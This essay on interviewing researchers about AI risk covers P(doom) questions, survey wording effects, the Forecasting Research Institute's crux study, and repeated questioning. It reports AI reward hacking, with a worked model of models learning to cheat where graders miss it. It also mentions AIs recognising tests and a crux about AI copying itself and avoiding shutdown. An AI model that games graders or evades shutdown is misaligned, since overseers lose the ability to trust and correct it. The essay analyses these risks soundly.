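P(doom) is shorthand for someone's probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Asking guests for theirs is a trademark of Shapira's show. In February 2026, Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, made his second appearance. About twelve minutes in, Shapira started to remind viewers of Byrnes's figure and waited for him to supply it. Byrnes answered, "Oh, don't make me say it," then said that if he had to pick a number it would be 90%, with "all sorts of caveats" about what that meant.

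Shapira told Byrnes that he was at the high end of the "sane zone" and that going above 90% would be a little overconfident, but didn't ask what the caveats were. A host who grades answers like this gives guests a reason to choose a respectable number. Byrnes seems to have been aware of that kind of pressure, because a few minutes earlier he had said people didn't all need to be pessimistic "to fit in with the cool kids".

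Byrnes's 90% and Greenblatt's 35 or 40% are estimates of different things, so the gap of at least 50 points between them doesn't show how much the two researchers disagree. Greenblatt was talking about a takeover by 2040, while Byrnes was answering a question from Shapira that set no date and didn't define doom. They also have different AIs in mind. Byrnes expects the danger to come from a new kind of AI that learns more as a human brain does, and he doubts that large language models could wipe out humanity and run the world by themselves. Greenblatt's scenarios start with the successors of today's models.

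Byrnes did explain one of his caveats without being asked. He admitted he struggled to picture a good outcome, but thought this was "partly about me" as well as about the world. He compared himself to someone watching a film in which the hero seems to have no way out. The audience knows the screenwriters will think of something, but nobody can assume that about the real world. Listeners who hear only "90%" will probably take it as an estimate of the danger, though it partly reflects how few good outcomes Byrnes can think of.

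Asking for a number takes a few seconds, and a listener who has never heard of the guest learns roughly where they stand. But Shapira had already learned something more useful before he asked. Byrnes had said he was the more pessimistic of the two because he expected a shift to a different kind of AI. That expectation is a good candidate for a crux, and the natural way to test it is to ask what Byrnes's number would be if the shift never came.

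Shapira also did this quite well with his own views. He arranged the interview to consider how his experience with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, should affect his P(doom). He said he used to think an AI might try to "optimize the universe" even when asked to make a cup of coffee, but was losing this belief because the agent finished its work and then waited for instructions. He called the change in his outlook slight. By explaining which belief was changing and why, he told listeners much more than they could have learned from a drop of a few points.

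### How the wording changes the answer

Unlike Greenblatt and Byrnes, most AI researchers haven't spent years thinking about their numbers, and the wording of a question can change their answers a great deal. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences several times since 2016. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart.

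The researchers' answers about extinction have a similar problem. Some gave the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and their median was 5%. Others gave the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second outcome is only one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. This looks like the mistake that Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made about Poland when they judged a more detailed story to be more likely than a simpler one.

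A third effect is that people seem to give later forecasts when they are given a period and asked for the probability. In 2016 AI Impacts asked some researchers when there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI, and their median answer was 40 years away. It asked others for the chance within 40 years, and their median answer was 30%. Wiblin asked Greenblatt for a probability, while Patel got a date from him. If Greenblatt is like the researchers in the survey, some of the two-year shift between his interviews may be due to how the question was asked.

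Very small risks are even harder to express. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5% among those who answered with a percentage, and 1 in 15 million among those who answered in odds and were shown some rare events as examples. Podcast guests who say "1%" may likewise mean "very unlikely". A host can find out by asking whether they would still say 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 10,000.

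### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

Structured elicitation, which collects experts' judgements through a fixed written procedure with defined questions, can give more reliable numbers than a podcast. The Forecasting Research Institute used it in a 2022 tournament for specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records at predicting world events. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much. At the end, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

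One forecast from the tournament shows why it's worth writing the numbers down. The superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the specialists expected it in 2030. AIs reached gold-medal standard in 2025, five years earlier than the specialists expected and ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected.

Some readers thought the tournament had failed to produce agreement because the participants hadn't engaged with each other enough, or hadn't understood the case for worrying about AI. The institute therefore ran a smaller project in April and May 2023, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and to agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project in detail.

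The researchers recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. For eight weeks, the two groups read background material, wrote out their reasoning on an online forum, and held about 35 hour-long moderated video calls. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse so severe that, for at least a million years, the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below a million.

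| | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11 AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI | 9 superforecasters and 2 specialists |
| Median time spent | 31 hours | 80 hours |
| Median risk by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median risk by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Range at the end | 2.4% to 55% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Median chance that AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
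| Median chance of a severe harm from AI in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The groups barely changed their estimates, and the discussions explain only part of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap between the groups. At the end, each participant listed the best arguments for both sides, and the arguments people listed for their opponents mostly matched the ones their opponents listed. This suggests that restating a guest's view well won't be enough to resolve a disagreement.

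The bottom row of the table is the most surprising. The groups were 10 points apart on the chance of harm over a thousand years, where harm included a halving of the population and very low well-being as well as extinction. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was therefore about when the harm would come and how bad it would be. The groups also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2045 and 2450. A host who asks a sceptic only for P(doom) by 2100 might never learn that the sceptic expects AI to end up with most of the power.

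### How much the best crux would settle

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. The researchers turned 33 of the best into questions that took about 10 minutes each to answer, and four into questions that took about an hour. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the risk if the event didn't happen.

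To see how much a crux would narrow the disagreement, the researchers paired each concerned participant with each sceptic and worked out how far apart the two would be, on average, once they knew the answer. Of the questions found in eight weeks of work, the one that would narrow the gap most was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair, knowing the answer would reduce the gap from 22.7 points to about 21.5, a drop of about 5%.

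The group medians help to explain why the figure is so low.

| By 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Sceptical: chance | Sceptical: risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about AI risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
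| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| US economic growth averages over 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

(Each figure is the median for its own question, so the figures in a row don't average out exactly.)

The finding about self-copying is a weaker crux than it sounds. It would raise the sceptics' estimate of the risk tenfold, but only to 1%, and they gave it just a 1% chance of happening. Rosenberg and colleagues call an event a "red flag" if it would change someone's mind a lot, however unlikely it is. Another example was two AI disasters in succession, the second deadlier than the first. The sceptics gave this a 0.25% chance, and would have put the risk at 1.3% if it happened.

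Mathematically, a firm sceptic can't expect to change their mind much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't also think there is a 20% chance that they will soon put it at 1%, because that alone would make their current estimate at least 0.2 × 1%, or 0.2%. The chance of such a change can be at most 10%. So if a guest with a very low P(doom) says they will probably be much more worried in a few years, either their number is wrong or they don't believe what they are saying.

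The second row is a lopsided crux of the kind Lewis complained about. If respected alignment researchers changed their minds, the concerned group's estimate would fall to 6%, but the sceptics' estimate wouldn't change. The third row shows how much the sceptics trusted other superforecasters. So for both groups, one of the most informative questions was what their own peers would come to believe. This could be sensible, because if many careful people change their minds, they have probably learned something. But a podcast guest is unlikely to say they would change their mind if their peers did.

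### What this implies for cruxes named in conversation

In a two- or three-hour interview, the guest usually has to name a crux on the spot. People who spent weeks looking for cruxes found that commonly discussed topics, such as AI's effect on economic growth in the next few years, made hardly any difference to their estimates of the risk. So when a guest says that some event in the next few years is the crux between them and the sceptics, the host should suspect that it is either a small part of the disagreement or a red flag. The host can quickly find out which by asking how likely the event is.

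Asking what the guest's estimate would be if the event happened takes more care. A guest might think that strict AI laws would reduce the risk, yet be more worried if governments passed them, because governments might act only after something alarming had happened. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that participants could read their question as being about either the event's own effect or everything it would reveal about the world, and they thought most had answered the second. A host can ask, "Would that worry you because of what it would cause or because of what you would learn from it?"

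AI risk researchers may still have important double cruxes, despite the 5% result. The project had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, and took place in spring 2023, when AIs were far less capable. The project's researchers also considered each event separately. If five unrelated cruxes each closed 5% of the remaining gap, together they would close about 23%. And questions that could be answered by 2030 may come too early to reveal much about 2100.

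Patel's change of mind in 2026 fits this explanation, because he was forecasting when superintelligence would arrive and could watch the relevant evidence come in. He was much slower to accept that a takeover was likely, a claim that depends on events that are further away and harder to test.

The institute's newer work includes questions about the near future, whose answers are easier to check. In November 2025 it reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, finds new cures for cancer and does years of research in days or weeks. The experts gave a 28% chance to a slow scenario, in which AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform the world. These figures also have a definition problem, because AI has become good at some of these things much sooner than others.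 An expert who expected superb software engineering and mediocre novels had to decide which scenario was closer.

People who disagree may also learn something from each other without changing their main estimate. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations on subjects other than AI. About 34% said they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group said that both theories had evolved, or that they now knew when their own idea held and when their opponent's did. These scholars could run studies together and see the results, whereas the people arguing about AI in 2023 mostly had to wait until 2030.

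An interviewer might therefore do better to ask about longer-term beliefs, even though nobody can settle them soon. Rosenberg and colleagues found four that divided the sceptics from the concerned group: how long AI will take to surpass people by a wide margin, how often AIs will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. They also found that, more generally, the sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been disastrous for others.

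Patel and Greenblatt got to the fourth of these beliefs when they discussed whether people would stop AI development after a smaller disaster. Two more figures would have shown how much this belief affected Greenblatt's estimate of 35 or 40%: the chance of a takeover if governments reacted firmly to the first serious disaster, and the chance if they didn't.

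## Going back to a question the guest did not answer

If Patel had asked for those two figures, he might not have got them. Greenblatt might not have known them, or might have thought they were the wrong figures to ask for. A guest who works for an AI company might have known them but not been free to say, and some guests would have talked about something else. A host who repeats the question in all four cases will waste a lot of time, because the first three call for a different question.

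| Why the guest didn't answer | What the host might hear | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know | "It's unclear how that turns out" | Which way do you lean, and what would you need to see to find out? |
| May not say | "I can't discuss my company" | What about the industry as a whole? Is this outside estimate too high or too low? |
| Rejects the question | "That's the wrong way to look at it" | What should I have asked? Would the answer to my question change your conclusion? |
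| Avoids it | A fluent answer to a neighbouring question | The same question again, in the same words |

A guest who is avoiding a question can pretend to have any of the other three reasons for not answering. The host can ask, "Is that something you don't know, or something you'd rather not say?", and an honest researcher loses little by choosing one.

### Paxman and Howard

The most famous repeated question in British broadcasting shows how hard the four kinds are to tell apart. On 13 May 1997 Jeremy Paxman interviewed Michael Howard on the BBC programme *Newsnight*. Howard had just lost his job as home secretary in a general election and was running for leader of the Conservative Party. Two years earlier, after an escape from Parkhurst prison, he had argued with Derek Lewis, the head of the prison service, about whether to suspend its governor. Lewis said Howard had threatened to overrule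 him. Howard had no right to order the suspension, and he had told the House of Commons that there was "no question of overruling" Lewis.

In *The famous Paxman-Michael Howard interview* (2025), a transcript from the French linguistics laboratory LIDILEM, Paxman asks Howard "Did you threaten to overrule him?" nine times in about a minute and tells him three times that he hasn't answered. Other accounts say he asked 12 or 14 times. Howard replied that he hadn't instructed Lewis or overruled him, and that the governor was not suspended.

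Paxman later told the American radio programme On the Media that once you have asked a question, "it's absolutely incumbent upon you to get an answer". His example was White House press conferences, where a powerful person can reply with a platitude and then call on someone else. If no one returns to the question, that person has evaded it without consequence. A minister also uses power on behalf of people who will never get to question him, so a host who moves on gives up their chance of an answer as well as his own.

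Asking again can also be informative when the guest never answers. Suppose viewers think there is a 50% chance that Howard made the threat. A minister who hadn't made it would dodge a plain question about it perhaps 5% of the time, and one who had would dodge it perhaps 60% of the time. Howard's refusal to answer should then raise their estimate to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.05), or about 92%.

This reasoning is much weaker when the guest is a researcher. Suppose a host asks whether a company's safety plan will work, and the plan is equally likely to be good or bad. Researchers with a bad plan might fail to answer 60% of the time, but even those with a good plan might fail to answer 40% of the time, because they don't know or can't say. A non-answer would then raise the chance that the plan is bad from 50% to only 60%.

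Paxman didn't get his answer that night. When he asked again in November 2004, Howard said, "As it happens, I didn't" (Brown, 2004, *Tories complain over Paxman interview*). In 2005 the Home Office released its papers on the affair at Howard's request, and they seemed to clear him only partly (LCCSA, 2005, *Secret Home Office papers on prison row fail to clear Howard*).

But repeating the question did draw two other remarks from Howard. Asked a fourth time, he said he had taken advice on what he could and couldn't do. Asked a ninth time, he said he had given Lewis his opinion "in strong language". Six days later his former deputy Ann Widdecombe used both remarks against him in a Commons speech recorded in Hansard. She said the remark about strong language was the true version of events, but that in 1995 Howard had denied personally telling Lewis to suspend the governor. She also argued that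 if he had taken advice on whether he could instruct Lewis, there had been a question of overruling him. Howard denied misleading MPs, saying in a statement quoted by The Independent that "everything I said was true".

It is still unclear which kind of non-answer Howard gave. During the interview he rejected the question, insisting that what mattered was what he had been entitled to do. Afterwards he said he had been unsure and needed to check the papers. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *Ducking the question* (2003), thought Howard was avoiding it because an admission would have meant that he had misled the Commons. Paxman could have tested these explanations by asking, "Do you remember whether you did?" Instead he kept going, partly because the next guest had walked out of the studio and a voice in his earpiece told him to fill the time.

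Wiblin accepts part of the case for persistence. In the 80,000 Hours conversation about his methods, he said there was good reason to ask very powerful people hard questions sometimes. But he objects only once, because he expects guests to repeat themselves, and Howard mostly did. Paxman got his two useful remarks while Howard was trying different ways to avoid the question. A researcher with one settled way of stating their view might have given him the same sentence nine times.

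### Questions with no safe answer

Sometimes a guest doesn't answer because of the question itself. Peter Bull, a psychologist at the University of York, measured how often politicians answer questions and summarised the results in *Slippery politicians?* (The Psychologist, 2003). He counted a response as a reply only if it gave the information the interviewer had asked for. Four British party leaders replied to 46% of questions in 33 television interviews. The average was 79% in three interviews with people who weren't politicians (Princess Diana, Monica Lewinsky and Louise Woodward, a British au pair convicted of manslaughter). None of the three was an expert explaining their work, but like most researchers, they had no party to defend.

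Bull draws on a theory by the psychologist Janet Bavelas and her colleagues, who argued that people equivocate when every possible reply would have bad consequences but they still have to reply. If a friend gives you a hideous present and asks whether you like it, you could lie or hurt their feelings, but most people say how thoughtful the friend is instead.

Bull tested this on politicians using the 2001 general election, when members of the public and professional interviewers both questioned the party leaders. He analysed six of these sessions.

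| Who asked | Questions with no safe answer | Questions the leaders answered |
|---|---|---|
| Professional interviewers | 58% | 47% |
| Members of the public | 19% | 73% |

An audience member asked Tony Blair, then prime minister, why the railways were worse after his four years in office. The question was hostile, but Blair could answer it by blaming years of underinvestment. David Dimbleby, the host, then asked Blair whether he was ashamed of British railways. "Yes" would have condemned his own government and "no" would have been unbelievable, so Blair said he wasn't proud of the railways.

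The wording may not explain the whole difference. A politician who ignores a voter in the room looks rude, so the leaders had another reason to answer the public. But they did tend to equivocate when professional interviewers asked questions with no safe answer.

An interviewer can easily set the same trap for an AI researcher. Asked "Is your employer being reckless?", a researcher could lose their job by saying yes or their colleagues' respect by saying no. The interviewer can seek much of the same information by asking "What would your employer need to do before you'd be comfortable with the next model?", which the researcher can answer without accusing anyone. A guest who rejects the first question may answer the second at length.

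Bull also suggested that a hard question might work better in an otherwise gentle interview, because the politician isn't expecting it. He didn't test this, but it offers a middle course between Paxman and Wiblin. The host can be friendly for two hours, then ask the one question that the guest's view seems to depend on, and return to it if the guest doesn't answer.

Repeating the question is the right response to only some of the many ways people avoid answering. *The analysis of political equivocation by British political leaders* (Bull, 2025) lists 43. *Theresa May gives fewer direct answers than other recent Conservative prime ministers* (University of Salford, 2019) reports Bull's finding that May, as prime minister, gave explicit answers to 27% of questions, compared with an average of 38% for party leaders. According to an article on the LSE blog, she ignored the question in 43% of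 her equivocal responses, altered it in 26%, and said or implied that she had already answered it in 19%.

A well-prepared host can check a guest's claim to have already answered the question elsewhere. Howard told Paxman that he had given a full account to the Commons, and a researcher may similarly say that they dealt with a point in an essay. If the host has read the essay, he can quote the relevant sentence and say what it doesn't answer.

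### Why punishing cheating might not teach honesty

Greenblatt had no obvious reason to avoid Patel's questions, so their August 2026 interview is a better test of whether repetition helps with researchers. His takeover scenario depended on AIs learning to hide their cheating when companies punished the cheating they caught. Patel kept returning to the question of why the AIs wouldn't just learn to be honest.

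| What Patel said | How Greenblatt answered |
|---|---|
| Parents punish children for bad behaviour, and most children don't grow up to be secret psychopaths. | Evolution gave children social instincts, and children don't get a vast number of chances to practise cheating. |
| AIs have behaved better in Anthropic's alignment tests as companies have used more reinforcement learning. If better results don't count against the pessimistic view, what would? | Better results are some evidence, but the AIs probably know they are in a test. He had expected bad behaviour to become rarer and more severe. |
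| Companies can also test and correct millions of copies of an AI, which parents can't do with a child. | That's true, but AIs still mislead him more than his human colleagues do. |
| Why doesn't punishing the cheating that people discover make AIs better behaved in general? | It does to some extent. The question is whether this outweighs all the cheating that nobody detects, which training reinforces. |

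Patel's first version of the question got a reasonable list of differences between AIs and children, but the list was hard to use because nobody knows how much each difference matters. The comparison came up again in the third round, and Greenblatt ended by saying it was "kind of unclear how these things shake out". If Patel had stopped there, Wiblin's warning about loops would have seemed about right.

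The second version was more productive because Patel asked what could prove Greenblatt wrong. Greenblatt said that since early 2025 he had expected AI misbehaviour to keep getting rarer. He admitted that this forecast had partly failed, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to misbehave more often than GPT-5.5. He did give Patel a forecast that somebody could check, though the error hardly counts against his worry, since the AIs did worse than he predicted.

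By the fourth version of his question, Patel had heard more of the scenario and asked directly about training. Greenblatt answered with a condition that researchers could measure, at least in principle.

In a simple model, an AI gets 1 point when its work looks successful and loses 1 point when a grader catches it cheating. Honest work on hard tasks succeeds 30% of the time, so it earns 0.3 points on average. If graders catch a share *d* of the cheating, cheating earns an average of (1 − *d*) − *d*, or 1 − 2*d*. Honest work therefore earns more when graders catch more than 35% of the cheating.

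That may be harder than it sounds if there are two kinds of cheating. Suppose graders catch 95% of crude tricks, such as copying the expected answers into the code, but only 10% of subtle ones, such as leaving out an awkward result. If nine in ten attempts are crude, graders catch an impressive 86.5% overall, but subtle cheating still earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points, far more than honest work.

What the AI learns then depends on how broadly it generalises. If it learns to treat all cheating alike, it will become honest. If it can tell the cheating people catch from the cheating they miss, it may learn to cheat wherever people can't find out. Greenblatt was worried about large categories of cheating that people consistently fail to detect. He also described a milder possibility, in which the AI learns to cheat only in a few specific situations, which turns out to be fine in practice.

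The guest said he didn't know how much undetected cheating would be dangerous, and he seems to have meant it. The natural follow-up was to ask what would settle the question, but Patel instead talked about how hard it would be to check the work of a superhuman AI. To find out, researchers could, for example, train several copies of a model on tasks with known ways to cheat, have the graders ignore a different share of the cheating for each copy, and see how large that share has to be before a copy starts cheating on new tasks.

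But he then said he hoped people could find better ways to check AIs' work before AIs took over the research. Greenblatt replied that this was "a bunch of my hope" as well. So whether people can detect cheating well enough and early enough is close to a double crux for this route to takeover. Better detection wouldn't remove all of Greenblatt's worry, because he could also imagine handing the research to honest, careful AIs that report they can't make the next generation safe in time.

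Patel got this far by changing the question each time. He added evidence, asked what would count against the view, and finally dropped the comparison with children. Paxman's method would have been a poor fit because Greenblatt had replied every time, but his replies weren't yet specific enough to test.

### Amodei's forecasts and Anthropic's spending

A company's chief executive has more to protect than Greenblatt did. In his February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel went back to two questions and got more of an answer to each the second time.

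The first question was when an AI would be able to learn, on the job, the skill that one of Patel's human video editors has after six months. Amodei described how an AI might do it, by using a computer, studying past episodes and asking the staff questions, but he didn't give a date. They moved on to coding, a trial in which AI slowed programmers down, and how much text a model can take in at once. Then Patel said he wanted an answer to the bigger question and asked for a year. Amodei guessed one to three years, which he called "more like a 50/50 thing", though he was at least 95% sure it would happen within ten.

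Patel then compared this forecast with Anthropic's spending. Amodei expected what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AIs that match Nobel Prize winners at intellectual work. That would be worth trillions of dollars, yet Anthropic's spending plans were more cautious than those of the biggest technology companies, as Fortune (2026) noted in its report on the interview. Patel said the caution would make sense if Amodei privately expected slower progress.

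Amodei answered this question without admitting either that he doubted his own forecast or that he was running his company badly. He said he was confident about the technology but less sure how soon customers would pay for it. Revenue might take a year or two to reach the trillions after the geniuses arrived, or even five, though he doubted it would take that long.

Anthropic's annual revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and stood at around $10 billion. At that rate it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But companies have to order data centres a year or two in advance. If Amodei ordered $1 trillion of computing power a year and revenue came to $800 billion, he said, Anthropic would go bankrupt. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would be only $250 billion at the end of 2027.

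Patel wasn't satisfied, and returned to the point from several directions:

- If other companies were slow to use the geniuses, they could start companies of their own or work on AI research, so there would be plenty for them to do. Amodei answered that being wrong by a single year would still destroy Anthropic.
- Even the slowest version of the one-to-three-year forecast seemed to require about $10 trillion of computing power by 2029. Amodei replied that the industry as a whole was on course to spend several trillion dollars a year by 2028 or 2029.
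- Patel pointed out that this was the whole industry, and estimated that Anthropic itself would be spending about $100 billion a year by 2027 or 2028. Amodei wouldn't give exact figures but said "these numbers are too small".

The last exchange shows a good way to question a guest who can't answer fully. Amodei couldn't disclose Anthropic's plans, but he could discuss the industry and tell Patel whether his estimate was too high or too low. Listeners probably wouldn't have learned this if Patel had asked directly for Anthropic's budget.

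After a long discussion of how AI companies might make a profit, Patel tried once more. He said Amodei's view seemed compatible with thinking AI was ten years away from producing trillions of dollars of value. "That's just not my view," Amodei said, and predicted that the industry would almost certainly have trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030. In his slow scenario, the geniuses arrive in 2028 and revenue takes another two years to reach the trillions.

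That forecast was the most useful result of Patel's persistence, because people will be able to check it in a few years. The chief executive of an AI company has commercial reasons to sound confident about AI and prudent about money, so his confidence alone is weak evidence.

The exchange also shows that spending is a weak test of what someone believes. A company that is 80% sure of a forecast may still refuse a bet that would bankrupt it in the other 20% of cases. Amodei attributed most of the uncertainty to revenue, but he had just told Patel that his one-to-three-year forecast for the technology was only about 50/50. That alone would be a good reason not to order $1 trillion of computing power. Patel could have asked how much more Anthropic would buy if Amodei knew for certain that the geniuses would arrive in 2028. The answer would have shown how much of the caution came from doubts about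 the technology rather than about customers.

### How listeners miss a dodge

Before a host can return to an unanswered question, he has to notice that the guest didn't answer it. Rogers and Norton (2011), in *The Artful Dodger*, found that people are surprisingly bad at this. They recorded versions of a mock political debate in which one speaker always gave the same answer, about universal health care. Some listeners heard the moderator ask him about health care, while others heard a question about illegal drugs or terrorism. Afterwards the listeners had to pick the question from four options, so guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

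| Experiment | What the moderator asked about | What else differed | Listeners who picked the right question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (333 people) | Health care | No special instructions | 88% |
| First | Drugs | No special instructions | 39% |
| First | Drugs | Listeners thought about whether they liked the speaker | 25% |
| First | Drugs | Listeners checked whether he answered | 69% |
| Second (243 people) | Drugs | Sound only | 54% |
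| Second | Terrorism | Sound only | 70% |
| Fourth (288 people) | Drugs | No text on the screen | 39% |
| Fourth | Drugs | The question stayed on the screen | 88% |

Many of the people who were wrong thought the moderator had asked about health care, so they remembered the subject of the answer as the subject of the question. The dodge worked best when the two subjects were close. People noticed when a speaker answered a question about terrorism by talking about health care, and such speakers got lower ratings for trust, likeability, honesty and competence. Speakers who answered a similar question got about the same ratings as those who answered the one they were asked.

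In the third experiment, with 275 people, some listeners heard a speaker answer the right question with many pauses and "um"s, while others heard a speaker fluently give the same answer to a similar question. The hesitant speaker was rated lower, at 2.78 out of 6 on average compared with 3.24. This is a problem for interviewers looking for cruxes, because a researcher working out an honest answer for the first time will often sound hesitant, while one giving a rehearsed answer to a neighbouring question will sound fluent.

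These were strangers judging a politician in a debate, and Rogers and Norton didn't test people who were asking the questions themselves. A host who wrote the question and cares about the answer should be better at noticing a dodge. But he also has to think of his next question while the guest is talking, and a guest who knows the subject well can switch to a question much closer to the original than drugs and health care are to each other. An expert who is willing to answer may also switch questions by accident. Asked whether AIs will be able to seize power, a researcher might explain at length why they would want to, without either person noticing the switch.

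A host can easily remedy this by keeping the question written down and reading it out again when the guest finishes. Rogers and Norton warn that constant checking could spoil a wide-ranging conversation, where the best remarks may have little to do with the question, so it makes sense to reread only the few questions that matter most. They also suspect that vague captions, such as "the economy", make dodging easier. Podcast chapter titles can have the same fault. In the Amodei interview, a title like "Anthropic's spending plans" would have fitted almost any answer. Patel instead called the spending chapter "If AGI is imminent, why not buy more compute?", so anyone who looks at the title can check the answer against it.

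## What recording for an audience does to the answer

Some questions are too hard for anyone to answer aloud in a few minutes, so a host can catch every dodge and still learn little. This was bothering Patel by December 2025. He wrote in *The mission*, a strategy note for his podcast, that some of the questions he cared about most required knowledge of several fields and hours or days of thought, and that his guests often couldn't answer them satisfyingly on the spot. After a week or more of research and hours of conversation, he kept asking himself, "what did I actually learn from this interview?" If he hadn't learned much, he didn't see how the audience could have.

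Patel also thought AI companies were becoming so closed that the best researchers couldn't explain their thinking clearly. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was an exception. He had nothing to promote when he came on the show, and Patel knew of nobody else at that level who was free to discuss everything.

An employer's limits on what a researcher can say can leave gaps in her answer, and can also lead her to give reasons other than her real ones. Suppose she expects fast progress because of an unpublished experiment at work. She can't mention the experiment, so she cites a published trend that she finds only mildly convincing. The host shows that the trend is weak, but her forecast doesn't change because she wasn't relying on that trend. She looks stubborn because the audience doesn't know about the experiment.

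Patel doubted that there were many important secrets. He thought people at AI companies were only a couple of months ahead of everyone else, and that nothing they knew would by itself persuade an outsider to expect human-level AI by 2027. His view seems reasonable for questions such as whether AIs will eventually take over, which no company's experiments can settle yet, but it's less reassuring when a guest is forecasting next year's models.

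Patel's solution was to write more essays. Between March and August 2026, the Dwarkesh Podcast released at least six of them as episodes. An essay gives Patel time to think, but it doesn't give the guest any. One reader suggested exchanging emails with a guest and condensing them into an essay, which would give both of them time, though the guest would still be writing for publication. Another wondered how the interviews would change if Patel pretended nobody was recording. The first reader had noticed that a guest may need longer to think, and the second that a guest may know the answer but not want the public to hear it.

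Patel's worry about learning so little now looks too gloomy, since he partly credited debates on the show with changing his forecast in 2026.

### What coaching rewards

Advice for podcast guests is mostly about the audience. Guests should prepare a pitch of under 100 words, allude to it in their first answer, and have three or four related ideas to cover. They should also list some favourite topics and steer the conversation towards them. When they practise, they should count how often they say "um" and record themselves again if it's more than once a minute.

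Steering towards favourite topics makes sense if the aim is for a half-attentive listener to remember one idea. But it often means answering a related question instead of the one asked, and listeners in Rogers and Norton's study rated speakers who did this fluently above speakers who answered the actual question hesitantly.

### When the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

The US Federal Reserve accidentally ran something close to an experiment on how publicity changes a conversation. Its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help prepare the minutes. Members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had transcribed them first and kept the transcripts. The Fed agreed to publish the old transcripts, and soon afterwards agreed to publish future ones after a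 five-year delay. Researchers can compare what members said before and after they knew the public would read their words.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, analysed the transcripts by computer and found that the meetings became more scripted after the change, with less back-and-forth and more numbers. The economy was changing too, so they also looked at whether newer members, who have more of a reputation to build, changed more than experienced ones.

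| Part of the meeting | Preparation | How newer members changed, relative to experienced ones |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the economy | Members prepare in advance | Used more numbers and covered more topics |
| What to do about interest rates | Members mostly improvise | Interjected less, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language |

Publicity seems to have made newer members prepare better and conform more. Hansen and colleagues thought the better preparation at least made up for the added conformity, because newer members had more influence on which topics their colleagues discussed. Other researchers counted words that signal a reasoned argument and found that publication had no effect of its own on how often members used them.

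For an interviewer looking for cruxes, the difference between the two parts of the Fed meeting matters more than the overall verdict. Guests can prepare their main arguments, but they usually have to improvise when a host asks what would change their mind. Newer members at the Fed became more timid in that kind of improvised discussion.

Disagreement may also have moved elsewhere. Calomiris (2020) argues that committee members negotiate embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting, so they don't show up in the votes. His figures work out to about 5.5 dissents a year by the Fed's governors from 1957 to 1993, but only four in total over the next 20 years. The presidents of the regional reserve banks, who also vote, went from about 4.6 dissents a year to 3.6. Both groups knew about the transcripts, so publication alone can't explain why the governors almost stopped dissenting. But if Calomiris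 is right, the transcripts leave out some of the most important arguments. Staff at an AI company could also argue among themselves and then give podcasts the version they agreed on.

Publicity doesn't always make people agree, though. According to the theories Hansen and colleagues review, people who are unsure of their expertise tend to conform, while people who know how good they are may exaggerate their differences from others.

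An audience can exaggerate a disagreement or hide it. Suppose two researchers privately put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% and 20%. The first works among people who find high numbers foolish, and says 5% in public. The second works among people who find low numbers complacent, and says 40%. Their public answers differ by 35 percentage points, though their private estimates differ by only 10. If both were trying to please the same audience, they might both say 15%, which would hide their disagreement.

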